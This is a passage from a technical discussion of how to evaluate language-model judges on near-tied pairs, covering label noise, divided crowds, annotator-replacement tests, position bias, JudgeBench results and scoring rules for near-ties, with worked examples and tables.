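The 8-point fall from a gap of three to a gap of four could easily be chance. The model judged each pair three times. The fall would be 1.0 standard error if its three answers always matched, and 1.8 if they were unrelated.

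More strikingly, the model scored 11 points below the prediction at a gap of four. That is 1.8 standard errors if its repeated answers always matched and 3.1 if they were unrelated. Models tend to repeat their answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. The pairs may also share texts, because each needs one text with the lowest score and one with the highest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may tell texts apart best at intermediate gaps, but testing that would take about 130 independent pairs at the widest gap.

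The reported data also don't match the paper's description. The four groups contain 675 pairs with three judgments each, but the paper describes 1,037 pairs with five judgments each. The judge was also weak. When it scored texts one at a time, its scores had almost no relation to the experts', so there was little reason to expect its accuracy to rise with a wider gap.

WritingPreferenceBench, another collection of creative writing, is of little use for studying close pairs because its builders removed them. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the collection includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agree on which text is better and the two texts' scores differ by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3.

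## Does a low score on close pairs mean a weak judge, noisy labels or a divided crowd?

A low score on close pairs has three possible explanations. The labels may be wrong because too few people rated the items. The judge may be unable to detect small but real differences. Or the averages may be close because the crowd contains groups with opposite tastes. More than one explanation can apply to the same test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

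### Two crowds with the same averages

Suppose 100 people rate four captions on the three-point scale. Captions C and D are mildly amusing, and nearly everyone gives both a 2. Caption E is a pun and caption F is deadpan. Fifty-two people love puns and dislike deadpan jokes, and the other 48 have the opposite taste.

| Caption | Ones | Twos | Threes | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
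| C | 0 | 96 | 4 | 2.04 | 0.20 |
| D | 4 | 96 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| E | 48 | 0 | 52 | 2.04 | 1.00 |
| F | 52 | 0 | 48 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

Both pairs have a margin of 0.08, so someone who sees only the averages would treat them alike. But hardly anyone would mind if a judge picked D over C, while a judge that picks F over E agrees with 48 people and disagrees with 52.

Direct votes are little better at telling the pairs apart. If the eight people who rated C and D differently vote for C and the other 92 pick at random, C will get about 54% of the votes. E will get 52%.

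The standard deviations do differ, and the wider spread of ratings in a divided crowd also makes label errors more likely. If these are the true averages and a new sample of 100 people rates each caption, the label will almost never be wrong for C and D, but it will be wrong about 29% of the time for E and F.

A wide spread of ratings suggests opposite tastes but doesn't prove them, though. If half the crowd gave every caption a 3 and the other half gave every caption a 1, each caption would have a standard deviation of 1.00, yet nobody would prefer one to another. To find groups with opposite tastes, an evaluator has to calculate the difference between each person's ratings of the two captions and look at the spread of those differences.

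### Checking the labels and the people

The most direct check on the labels is to have a second group of people rate the same pairs. If two equally large groups each get a share e of the labels wrong, and their errors are independent, then

share of matching labels = (1 − e)² + e²

If the two groups agree on 62.5% of the pairs, e is 25%. An evaluator without a second group can split the original raters in half at random. The full crowd is more reliable than either half. If each half has an error rate of 25%, the full crowd's is about 17%.

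These figures are too low if some pairs have much higher error rates than others. Under the earlier bell-curve model of true margins, the same 62.5% agreement implies an error rate of 29% for each half and 23% for the full crowd.

An evaluator who checks labels by comparing two halves of the ratings must not use those same ratings to select the close pairs. When the overall margin is near zero, the halves often have margins in opposite directions that cancel out. For an observed margin d with standard error s, the halves agree with probability 2Φ(d/s) − 1, whatever the true margin is. With a margin of 0.05 and 100 ratings per caption, that probability is 39%, below the 50% expected by chance. The evaluator can avoid this problem by selecting the pairs with one group's ratings and comparing the labels from two other groups.

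Asking the same people again shows whether their preferences are stable. For captions C and D, only about 54% would repeat their first choice, because most of them chose at random. For E and F, everyone would repeat their choice. The two pairs had almost the same vote shares, but the repeat votes would show that most people were indifferent between C and D and that the crowd was divided over E and F.

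An evaluator can test whether the judge is weak by comparing it with people whose votes did not contribute to the labels. If these people score 75% on the close pairs and the judge scores 55%, the pairs contain a difference that people can detect and the judge mostly misses. If both score 55%, the judge is no worse than a person. The people's own votes must be left out of the labels because including them would inflate their scores. If three voters all flip coins, for example, each will match the majority 75% of the time because their own vote helps decide it.

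By this measure, the fine-tuned caption model was not weak on the closer pairs, because it scored about as well as the average expert.

### Correcting a score for wrong labels

The estimate of e can go into the correction given earlier, a = 1/2 + (A − 1/2) / (1 − 2e), where A is the judge's observed accuracy and a is its true accuracy. If 25% of the labels are wrong, an observed score of 63% implies a true accuracy of 76%. The caption model scored 63.2%, and the earlier estimate of 2% to 8% wrong labels raises that to only 64% to 66%.

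*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) calls the true figure "oracle accuracy" and warns that many benchmarks have confused it with agreement with people's combined labels. The formula connects the two only if the judge is equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs. Without that assumption,

a = A − e + 2em

where m is the judge's accuracy on the mislabelled pairs. With an observed score of 63% and an e of 25%, the true accuracy is 76% if m is also 76%. If the judge makes the same mistake as the crowd on every mislabelled pair, m is zero and the true accuracy is 38%, worse than guessing. If it gets all of those pairs right, the true accuracy is 88%.

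A shared bias lowers m, so the correction makes the judge look too good. Suppose the test is meant to reflect the taste of all the magazine's readers, but visitors to the rating page are unusually fond of short captions, and so is the judge. The correction would then treat some of the judge's mistakes as correct answers that bad labels had hidden. Splitting the raters in half would not reveal the problem, because both halves would share the bias. Detecting it would require ratings from a different group of readers.

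The correction also doesn't account for a divided crowd. With enough ratings, the label for E and F would almost certainly be the caption that 52% prefer. The label error rate would then be near zero, so the correction would barely change the judge's score, even if the judge had agreed with the other 48%.

### Agreement with one person and with the average

A perfect judge of the crowd's average can score 100% if the labels are free of error. If the label is instead one randomly chosen person's preference, the same judge's expected accuracy on a pair is the share of people who prefer the more popular item. Two randomly chosen people agree even less often, because either may be in the minority.

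| Share who prefer the favourite | Perfect judge against the crowd's label | Perfect judge against one person | One person against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100% | 52% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 52% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 91% |

The third column also gives the score an ordinary person can expect against the crowd's label. By the rough conversion between ratings and votes described earlier, the margins of 0.53 and 0.23 in the two caption tasks correspond to vote shares of about 63% and 56%. Non-experts in those studies scored between 55% and 61% on the easier pairs and 52% on the harder ones, so ordinary differences in taste could explain much of why people score so low on this test.

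*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that when a label has only a 60% chance of being right, experts and non-experts can both expect to score about 60%, so the test may not distinguish them. The paper also cites a study in which models scored 67% and people scored 57%, so agreement between people is not an upper limit on a model's score.

A judge gets an unfair advantage when its agreement with the crowd average is compared with people's agreement with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage on three sets of ratings of programmers' work, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

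One set contained commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message gave the reason for the change. On the messages they disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57. The remaining gap could be due to chance. It shrank to 0.03 when three raters determined which messages were contested and the other three supplied the ratings for the comparison.

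Selecting contested items can make a judge appear better than the raters who disagreed on them. On a set of code summaries with three human ratings each, GPT-4 Turbo seemed far better than people at judging the most disputed summaries. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person also appeared to beat the others, by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. The other two raters were bound to agree poorly, because the summaries were selected for that disagreement.

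### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators, based on comparing the model with held-out people. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The evaluator leaves out one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. The evaluator then calculates the percentage of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the percentage on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Because people cost more than models, the evaluator subtracts an allowance from the annotator's percentage, typically 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. The model beats the annotator if its percentage is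 significantly higher than this reduced figure. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator, adjusts for the number of comparisons, and passes the model if it beats at least half of them.

Close pairs produce many ties. Suppose three readers each choose between captions A and B. If the evaluator leaves out one reader and the other two disagree, each caption matches one of their choices, so the model and the left-out reader tie whatever they choose.

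Even a judge that guesses can pass if there are enough ties. If the three readers and the model all flip coins on 100 pairs, the model will tie with each reader on about 75 pairs, and each side will do better on about 12 of the rest. With an allowance of 20 points, the model will nearly always pass. It is as good as these readers, but only because they are guessing too. Calderon and colleagues expect heavy disagreement to make the test harder to pass in general, but they warn that a model can pass by beating weak annotators. They recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and, when agreement is low, using more items and an allowance below 10 points.

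On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time and did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items, but it did not beat any of the three experts. Each item had only about two annotators, so most comparisons relied on one other annotator's opinion.

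The researchers also proved that the best possible model under this test always gives the majority's answer, or the average when the answers are numbers. On captions E and F, that model would always choose E. A model that passes the test follows the crowd's overall preference, but may still represent a large minority badly.

The original test also requires the same people to rate all the items, and the New Yorker's raters don't do this. *AltRA-Test* removes this requirement. It draws several human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set amount. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each model. The paper recommends the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, on the same kind of scale that He and colleagues used.

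A model can also pass this version while disagreeing with a smaller group, so the paper suggests testing each group separately when the evaluator knows who is in each one. *Whose Gold?* (2026) also measures judges against separate populations of annotators and reports that the populations disagree widely on individual items.

### When a person would accept either answer

Someone who finds two captions equally funny has no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call it "rating indeterminacy" when a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. Indeterminacy often arises because the instructions are vague or context is missing. For example, a comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. This differs from a divided crowd, where each person may be quite certain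 of their answer.

Most tests require one answer even when more than one is acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues proved that these forced choices do not reveal which answers people would have accepted, unless the instructions explain how to choose in such cases. For example, if half of a crowd answers "yes" and half answers "no", everyone might have accepted both answers, or each person might have accepted only the one they gave.

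The experiments tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model both to choose one answer and to list every answer it considered reasonable. The models resolved uncertain cases very differently. In one task about fluent writing, a model that chose the negative answer had a 10% to 53% chance of also listing the positive one as reasonable, depending on the model.

The researchers then selected the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices and checked how well it reproduced decisions based on all the answers people would accept. On a task about toxic comments, they selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best judge was actually Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of eight on agreement with forced choices. Claude's decisions about which comments to block were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were.

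The existing datasets did not record every answer that people would have accepted, so the researchers simulated these answers, varying how often someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Until that rate reached about 20% to 30%, the best measures based on forced choices did almost as well as those based on all acceptable answers. Beyond that, collecting both a forced choice and all acceptable answers for just 100 items recovered most of the lost performance. The experiments show that forced choices can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

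### What sways a judge when the main difference is small

A judge that cannot find a difference in quality may still have a strong preference. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found this using questions with known answers. In almost 58% of its comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness was no reason to prefer either one.

Repetition after the final answer was one cue that did influence the judge. It happens when a model fails to stop and repeats its last sentence or the whole exchange. In an experiment with 500 pairs, the researchers appended three copies of the question and answer to one of the two answers. OpenAI's o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time without the added text, 29% when the first answer had it, and 81% when the second did. When only one answer was correct, the effect was small enough to be due to chance, although the data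 could not rule out a moderate effect.

Repetition was more common in wrong answers, so a judge has some reason to penalize it. But doing so could distort the judge's score on close pairs. If a judge penalizes a feature, it may score lower than its sense of quality would allow when the crowd ignores that feature, and higher when the crowd dislikes it too. Adding the feature to one item and repeating the comparison shows how much it affects the judge's choice.

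A judge may also score low because it notices the same differences as the crowd but weighs them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to choose between responses in 50,013 pairs, and to say which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as detail or warmth. They then used part of the reference labels to learn new weights for these qualities, leaving the models' judgments of each quality unchanged. On the remaining pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of their disagreement with the labels therefore came from different priorities.

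People can disagree for the same reason. In a small study of 23 selected pairs, seven people agreed on which response was better in 62% of comparisons, but agreed on which response had more of a given quality in 92%. The models had disagreed on most of these pairs, so the figures do not describe people's disagreements in general.

When two model judges both disagreed with the reference label, they agreed with each other about the individual qualities 90.9% of the time, nearly as often as when both matched the label (92.2%). When they chose opposite responses, they still agreed about the qualities 85.9% of the time. These figures count only judgments that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Without that filter, agreement was 76.2% when both judges disagreed with the label.

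Two judges also both disagreed with the label in 18.5% of the comparisons. They matched it about 69% of the time on average, so if their disagreements with it had been independent, both would have disagreed only about 9% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise warns that correlated errors undermine panels of language-model judges. Several models rejecting the same label is therefore weak evidence that the label is wrong, because they may share a bias. New ratings from people would be better evidence.

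## Can a hard subset change which judge looks best?

A hard subset can change which judge looks best, although wrong labels rarely do this by themselves. Label errors that are unrelated to the judges' errors shrink the gap between two judges, but the better judge still has the higher expected score as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The order changes only if random variation exceeds the remaining gap, if one judge is better on close comparisons and the other on clear ones, or if one judge makes the same mistakes as the crowd.

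### What it takes to reverse two judges

Chance affects the ranking more in a hard subset because there are fewer pairs and the gap between judges' scores is narrower. Suppose two judges have true accuracies of 80% and 75%, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, the worse judge scores higher about 0.3% of the time. On a subset of 100 pairs, this happens 18% of the time, even if both judges are as accurate as before. If 30% of the subset's labels are wrong, it happens 34% of the time.

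Collecting more pairs won't help if the judges are good at different kinds of pairs. Here judge X does better on pairs with wide margins and judge Y on close ones.

| Test | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wide pairs only | 92% | 82% |
| Close pairs only | 60% | 68% |
| 20% close pairs | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| 65% close pairs | 71.2% | 72.9% |
| 65% close pairs, with 30% of their labels wrong | 67.3% | 65.9% |

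X scores higher overall when close pairs make up less than 56% of the test. Wrong labels on the close pairs raise that threshold to 76%, because they shrink Y's advantage on close pairs but not X's advantage on wide pairs. Label errors can therefore change which judge scores higher on the whole test, even if they only shrink the gap between the judges within each range of margins.

Two judges of the kind Thurstone described would never change places like this, because the one whose impressions scatter more is worse at every margin. Y must be making a different kind of mistake. For example, it might misunderstand 36% of the cartoons and guess on those, but detect small differences in quality between captions on the rest. The order of the judges hardly changed between the two caption tasks, so differences of this kind between judges were probably small there.

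A shared bias can also put the worse judge ahead. Let a₁ and a₂ be the true accuracies of two judges, m₁ and m₂ their accuracies on the mislabelled pairs, and e the label error rate. The gap between their scores is

A₁ − A₂ = (a₁ − a₂) − 2e(m₁ − m₂)

Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong. The first judge has a true accuracy of 70% on both correctly labelled and mislabelled pairs, so it scores 60%. The second has a true accuracy of 62% overall but only 40% on mislabelled pairs, because it tends to make the crowd's mistakes. It scores 67%. With an 8-point gap in true accuracy, the second judge scores higher if its accuracy on mislabelled pairs is more than 16 points below the first judge's. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, it would have to be more than 80 points below. Close pairs are mislabelled more often than wide ones, so a bias shared with the crowd is far more likely to reverse the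 ranking of two judges on close pairs.

Even with sound labels, stylistic bias can favour different judges in different subsets. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compares JEV with GPT-6 on chat answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. JEV led by 10.1 points when the better answer was more elaborate and trailed by 9.1 points when the worse answer was more elaborate. If a crowd overrated elaborate answers, its labels would favour JEV.

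### How pairs get into the subset

Building a hard subset from the pairs with the smallest observed margins concentrates wrong labels in it. In the earlier example of captions with 100 ratings each and widely spread true margins (τ = 0.30), 10% of all labels are wrong. Only an eighth of the pairs have observed margins below 0.05, but they contain half of the wrong labels. About 41% of the labels in that subset are wrong, so judges with true accuracies of 80% and 70% on it would score about 56% and 54%.

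An evaluator can also build a hard subset from the pairs that an earlier judge got wrong. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy compares 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, and the evaluator keeps the 200 it missed. That judge scores 0% on the subset. An equally accurate judge with unrelated errors scores 80%, and a model from the same family that shares half of the first judge's mistakes scores 50%.

This method also selects mislabelled pairs, because a judge that is right about one is scored as wrong. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, about 31% of those in the subset would be. Using several judges' errors does not remove the problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* sorted test items by how many of 13 other models got them wrong. On the 311 items that at least ten got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and many of the labels were questionable. The two judges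 also scored almost the same on items that all 13 models got right. GPT-6's lead came from items of medium difficulty.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to tell correct answers from versions with planted errors, and built two hard subsets. The first contained 245 items that at least one of the models had missed. The second contained 139 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made harder without using the judges' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on the first subset and GPT-4o-mini about 27%. On the second, they scored 76% and 51%. Choosing items by the judges' errors probably exaggerated the gap, since a weak judge makes many of those errors, but the two subsets also contain different material.

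One apparent reversal disappeared in the independent subset. Claude Haiku 4.5 had beaten Sonnet by 11.3 points at spotting answers that left out an important qualification, but there it trailed by 3.4 points. The subset had only 30 such pairs, too few to show which model was better.

Pairs selected because one model gets them wrong can also be hard for other models. *MedFabric* (2026), a test of whether models can detect fabricated details in medical answers, used GPT-4o to find difficult pairs. Two Qwen models later solved well under half of them. Of the pairs that were hard for the smaller Qwen model, 79% were also hard for the larger one, though models from the same family might share weaknesses.

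Selecting pairs on which raters disagree tends to pick out pairs that divide the crowd. Suppose every pair in the subset is like captions E and F, where 52% of people prefer the pun and 48% the deadpan joke. If every label correctly records the majority preference, a judge that always picks the pun scores 100% and one that always picks the deadpan joke scores 0%. In a different crowd, where 52% prefer the deadpan joke, the scores would be reversed. The ranking of the judges would depend on a slim majority, even if neither judge is better at recognising a good joke.

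### Judges that contradict themselves

Close pairs also make judges less consistent. A judge has position bias if the order of the items affects its choice, for example if it favours whichever comes first. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on more than 150,000 comparisons and found that this bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers.

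*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports the same pattern for pairs of finance questions, sorted by how clear each judge considered the difference. Swapping the order reversed 27% to 44% of the verdicts that the judges called close, depending on the model, but only 2% to 5% of those they called very clear. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025), judgments of research papers were also more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak.

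Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared wide and narrow gaps in answer quality using 650 questions with six answers each. For the easier set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. For the harder set, one model wrote all six. A judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and its inconsistency score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ.

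| Judge | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

GPT-4o-mini was more consistent than Claude 3 Haiku on the easier set and less consistent on the harder one. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions. They are not quite comparable with the models' figures because different people judged the two orders, so ordinary differences in taste count as inconsistency for people but not for the models.

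A judge can also contradict itself across several pairs by making non-transitive choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older models compare answers from three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were non-transitive in 4.0% of cases when the three systems were far apart in quality, and in 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% whatever the gap. Random choices would be non-transitive 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been close to guessing. The order of the answers affected at least one of its three choices in more than 96% of cases.

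### Brocai and Becker's case for wide pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that these contradictions are weak evidence of how good a judge is. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge will sometimes flip its verdict on two nearly equal texts, and these flips tend to average out when the evaluator combines many comparisons into a ranking. A wrong verdict on two very different texts harms the ranking more.

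They base this on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed verdicts. If two items differ by Δ in log strength, the probabilities of the two possible verdicts are 1 / (1 + e^−Δ) and 1 / (1 + e^Δ). Dividing the first by the second gives e^Δ, whose logarithm is Δ, so reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the size of the gap. A mistake at a gap of 2 therefore lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one at a gap of 0.2, whereas ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

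The calculation shows that an error on a wide pair is stronger evidence against a judge than an error on a close one, but not that close pairs are uninformative. Under the same model, the information one verdict gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the better item's chance of winning. That product is 0.25 for evenly matched items and 0.105 at a gap of 2.

Brocai and Becker then simulated judges that each agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges with more disagreements on pairs with wide margins ranked the items worse, even though all the judges had the same agreement score. The differences in ranking quality were smaller when overall agreement was higher, and also when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people.

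This result is partly due to measuring ranking quality by the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true one. Large displacements lower this correlation much more than small ones. In a ranking of 200 texts, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's rank correlation by 0.0000015, while swapping two texts 100 places apart lowers it by 0.015. An evaluator who cares about the exact order of the top few items would need a different measure.

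The experiments used real texts and six small models: GPT-5.4 nano and mini, two Ministral 3 models and two Gemma 3 models. The models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, judging each pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker measured how often each model chose the same text both times, across all pairs, in the quarter with the narrowest gaps in the human ranking, and in the quarter with the widest. They then checked how well each measure predicted the quality of the model's own ranking.

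| Measure | Correlation with ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Consistency on the widest quarter of pairs | 0.897 |
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.559 |
| Consistency on the narrowest quarter of pairs | 0.245 |
| Share of inconsistent verdicts that favour the first text | 0.126 |
| Share of non-transitive triples | −0.608 |

Only the correlation for the widest pairs was statistically significant after a correction for testing five measures. On the school texts, the smaller Gemma model kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs, and in 9% of the narrowest quarter. Its ranking still correlated with the teachers' at 0.676, almost the same as the 0.691 for GPT-5.4 nano, which kept its verdict in 78% of pairs.

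Of the two GPT models, nano was more consistent on the school-text pairs with the narrowest margins (72% to 66%), and mini was more consistent on those with the widest (96% to 90%). Mini also produced the better ranking, with a correlation of 0.825. An evaluator who chose between them by their consistency on close pairs would have picked the one that produced the worse ranking.

The correlations use only 12 data points, one for each of six models on two datasets. If the points were independent, the 95% range would be roughly −0.4 to 0.7 for the pairs with the narrowest margins and 0.7 to 0.97 for those with the widest. The data therefore cannot rule out a fairly strong correlation on the narrowest-margin pairs.

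Splitting the published figures by dataset also weakens the contrast between wide and close pairs. On the school texts, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.81 with consistency on wide pairs and 0.03 with consistency on close pairs. On the essays, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.83. Each figure is based on just six models, but only the school texts support the finding that consistency on close pairs hardly matters.

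The essays' six-point scale is also coarse, and 28% of the pairs had equal scores. Brocai and Becker repeated the analysis without those pairs and got the same result for wide gaps. They also note that both datasets come from education, and that larger models would have done too well on them to show much variation.

The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer text is perfectly consistent, however often it is wrong. The results are therefore a good reason not to reject a judge for being inconsistent on close pairs, but its accuracy on correctly labelled close pairs may still matter.

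### When the close pairs are the ones that matter

A judge that misorders texts of similar quality can still produce a useful ranking of 200 varied texts, but it can't reliably compare two leading AI systems, because their outputs are close in quality. Brocai and Becker accept this, and expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and the systems being tested become more alike.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge compared two of Meta's models, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, ten times with identical settings and reversed the usual winner in four runs. Different judges mostly agreed about the strong and weak systems, and disagreed mainly about the middle of the leaderboard. A judge's good record on pairs with wide margins is therefore little help in choosing between two systems in the middle.

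Close pairs also matter when a judge picks the best of several good candidates. In rejection sampling, a developer has one model write several answers to the same request and keeps the one the judge rates highest. The answers tend to be similar in quality because the same model wrote them, which is why Feng and colleagues built their harder set that way. If every choice were between two close drafts, judge Y from the first example would find the better one 68% of the time and judge X 60%, although X scores higher on a test with mostly wide pairs. Each mistake would do little harm, since the drafts are nearly equal, but X's higher accuracy on wide pairs would not help.

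### JudgeBench and difficult pairs with known answers

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs that are difficult to judge but whose labels are not in doubt. The researchers took hard questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. A program checked the answers, and GPT-4o-mini checked them again to catch correct answers that the program had rejected for their formatting. The researchers kept the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, differences in style give a judge little help in choosing between them.

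A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict. A judge that guesses at random each time therefore scores 25%, although the paper gives 50% as the score for random guessing. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and the best model, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, 80.9%.

Current models do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 350 pairs. Those scores come from showing each pair in only one order, so the original rule could only lower them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.8%, the best of the seven somewhat older models tested by Li and colleagues, who required the right answer in both orders. These pairs separated the leading judges in 2025, but the top scores are now so high that the leaders can't differ by much.

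With reliable labels, difficult pairs can widen the gap between judges. JEV and GPT-6 both scored 92.5% on pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, but JEV fell behind GPT-6 on the harder JudgeBench, scoring only 78.6%. A human reviewer who did not know the labels or the judges' answers examined the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57, sided with JEV on one, and reached no decision on 11, so bad labels cannot explain GPT-6's lead.

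Harder items do not always have this effect, even when a program supplies the right answers. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested six judges that rated how well AI agents used software tools. When the judges could see a reference answer, the gap between the best and worst judges on one set of agent outputs fell from 8.9 points on easy items to 4.4 on hard ones. Without the reference, it rose from 2.0 to 4.3.

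JudgeBench also contains a clear reversal caused by selection. On pairs built from GPT-4o's answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the more accurate judge, by 64.3% to 56.6%. When Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude's answers, GPT-4o was more accurate, by 53.9% to 44.8%. Each model did worse than the other on questions chosen because it had answered them inconsistently. Having a model outside the comparison write the answers would avoid this handicap, unless that model is closely related to one of the judges.

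This method can rarely be used for taste, because no program can check which of two captions is funnier. The nearest equivalent is to damage one item on purpose, as Fan and Williamson did by adding noise to speech. An evaluator could likewise spoil a caption's punchline and be fairly sure which version is better. But that tests whether a judge notices a flaw, not whether it can choose between two good jokes with different ideas. Rewriting crowd-rated captions to make them harder to tell apart can invalidate the original label because, as Li and colleagues point out, people's preferences apply to the texts they read.

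## How should an evaluator score near-ties?

An evaluator should keep near-ties in the test, report results on them separately, and choose the main scoring rule to suit how the judge will be used. The rule determines how much near-ties count, so it can change which of two judges scores higher.

### Ten pairs and two judges

The table below shows ten invented pairs of captions. Each caption has 100 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.7, so every margin has a standard error of 0.099. The vote shares are estimated from the margins using the rough conversion described earlier. Each judge gives a probability that people would prefer the labelled caption, and its choice counts as correct when that probability is above 50%. As in the previous section, judge X does better on wide pairs and judge Y does better on close ones.

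| Margin | Vote share for the label | Judge X's probability | Judge Y's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 35% (wrong) | 52% (right) |
| 0.04 | 51% | 65% (right) | 54% (right) |
| 0.07 | 52% | 40% (wrong) | 53% (right) |
| 0.10 | 52% | 35% (wrong) | 56% (right) |
| 0.14 | 53% | 70% (right) | 47% (wrong) |
| 0.18 | 54% | 40% (wrong) | 58% (right) |
| 0.25 | 56% | 75% (right) | 60% (right) |
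| 0.35 | 59% | 80% (right) | 46% (wrong) |
| 0.45 | 61% | 85% (right) | 62% (right) |
| 0.60 | 65% | 90% (right) | 44% (wrong) |

Some scoring rules also need a definition of a tie. Here, a judge's prediction counts as a tie when its probability is between 45% and 55%, which happens five times for Y and never for X. The crowd's verdict counts as a tie when the margin is less than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.194, as it is for the six closest pairs.

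| Rule | Judge X | Judge Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every pair | 60% | 70% | Y |
| Drop margins below 0.05 | 62.5% | 62.5% | neither |
| Drop margins below 0.10 | 71% | 57% | X |
| Drop pairs that are not statistically clear | 100% | 50% | X |
| "Tie" as a third answer | 40% | 60% | Y |
| "Tie" as a third answer, after tie calibration | 100% | 80% | X |
| Half credit when the judge ties | 60% | 65% | Y |
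| Half credit when the crowd ties | 70% | 50% | X |
| Weight pairs by margin | 83% | 50% | X |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.007 | Y |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.771 | 0.697 | Y |

Ten pairs are far too few to compare real judges, but the same reversals can happen in a large test if the judges have different strengths.

### Keeping or dropping close pairs

Keeping every pair is the simplest rule. The evaluator has no threshold to adjust, and a judge gets credit for every difference it detects, however small. But a wrong label counts as much as a right one. If the observed margins were the true ones, about 1.3 of the six closest labels would be wrong on average, and a perfect judge would score about 87% on the whole set. Y's lead comes entirely from those six pairs.

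Dropping pairs below a fixed margin removes many of the wrong labels and is easy to explain. The two-point filter in *TASTE* worked this way. But the score then covers only the remaining pairs, and there is rarely a strong reason to choose one cut-off over another. In the example, the judges tie with a cut-off of 0.05, but X leads by 14 points with a cut-off of 0.10. A fixed margin also ignores the number of ratings behind each pair.

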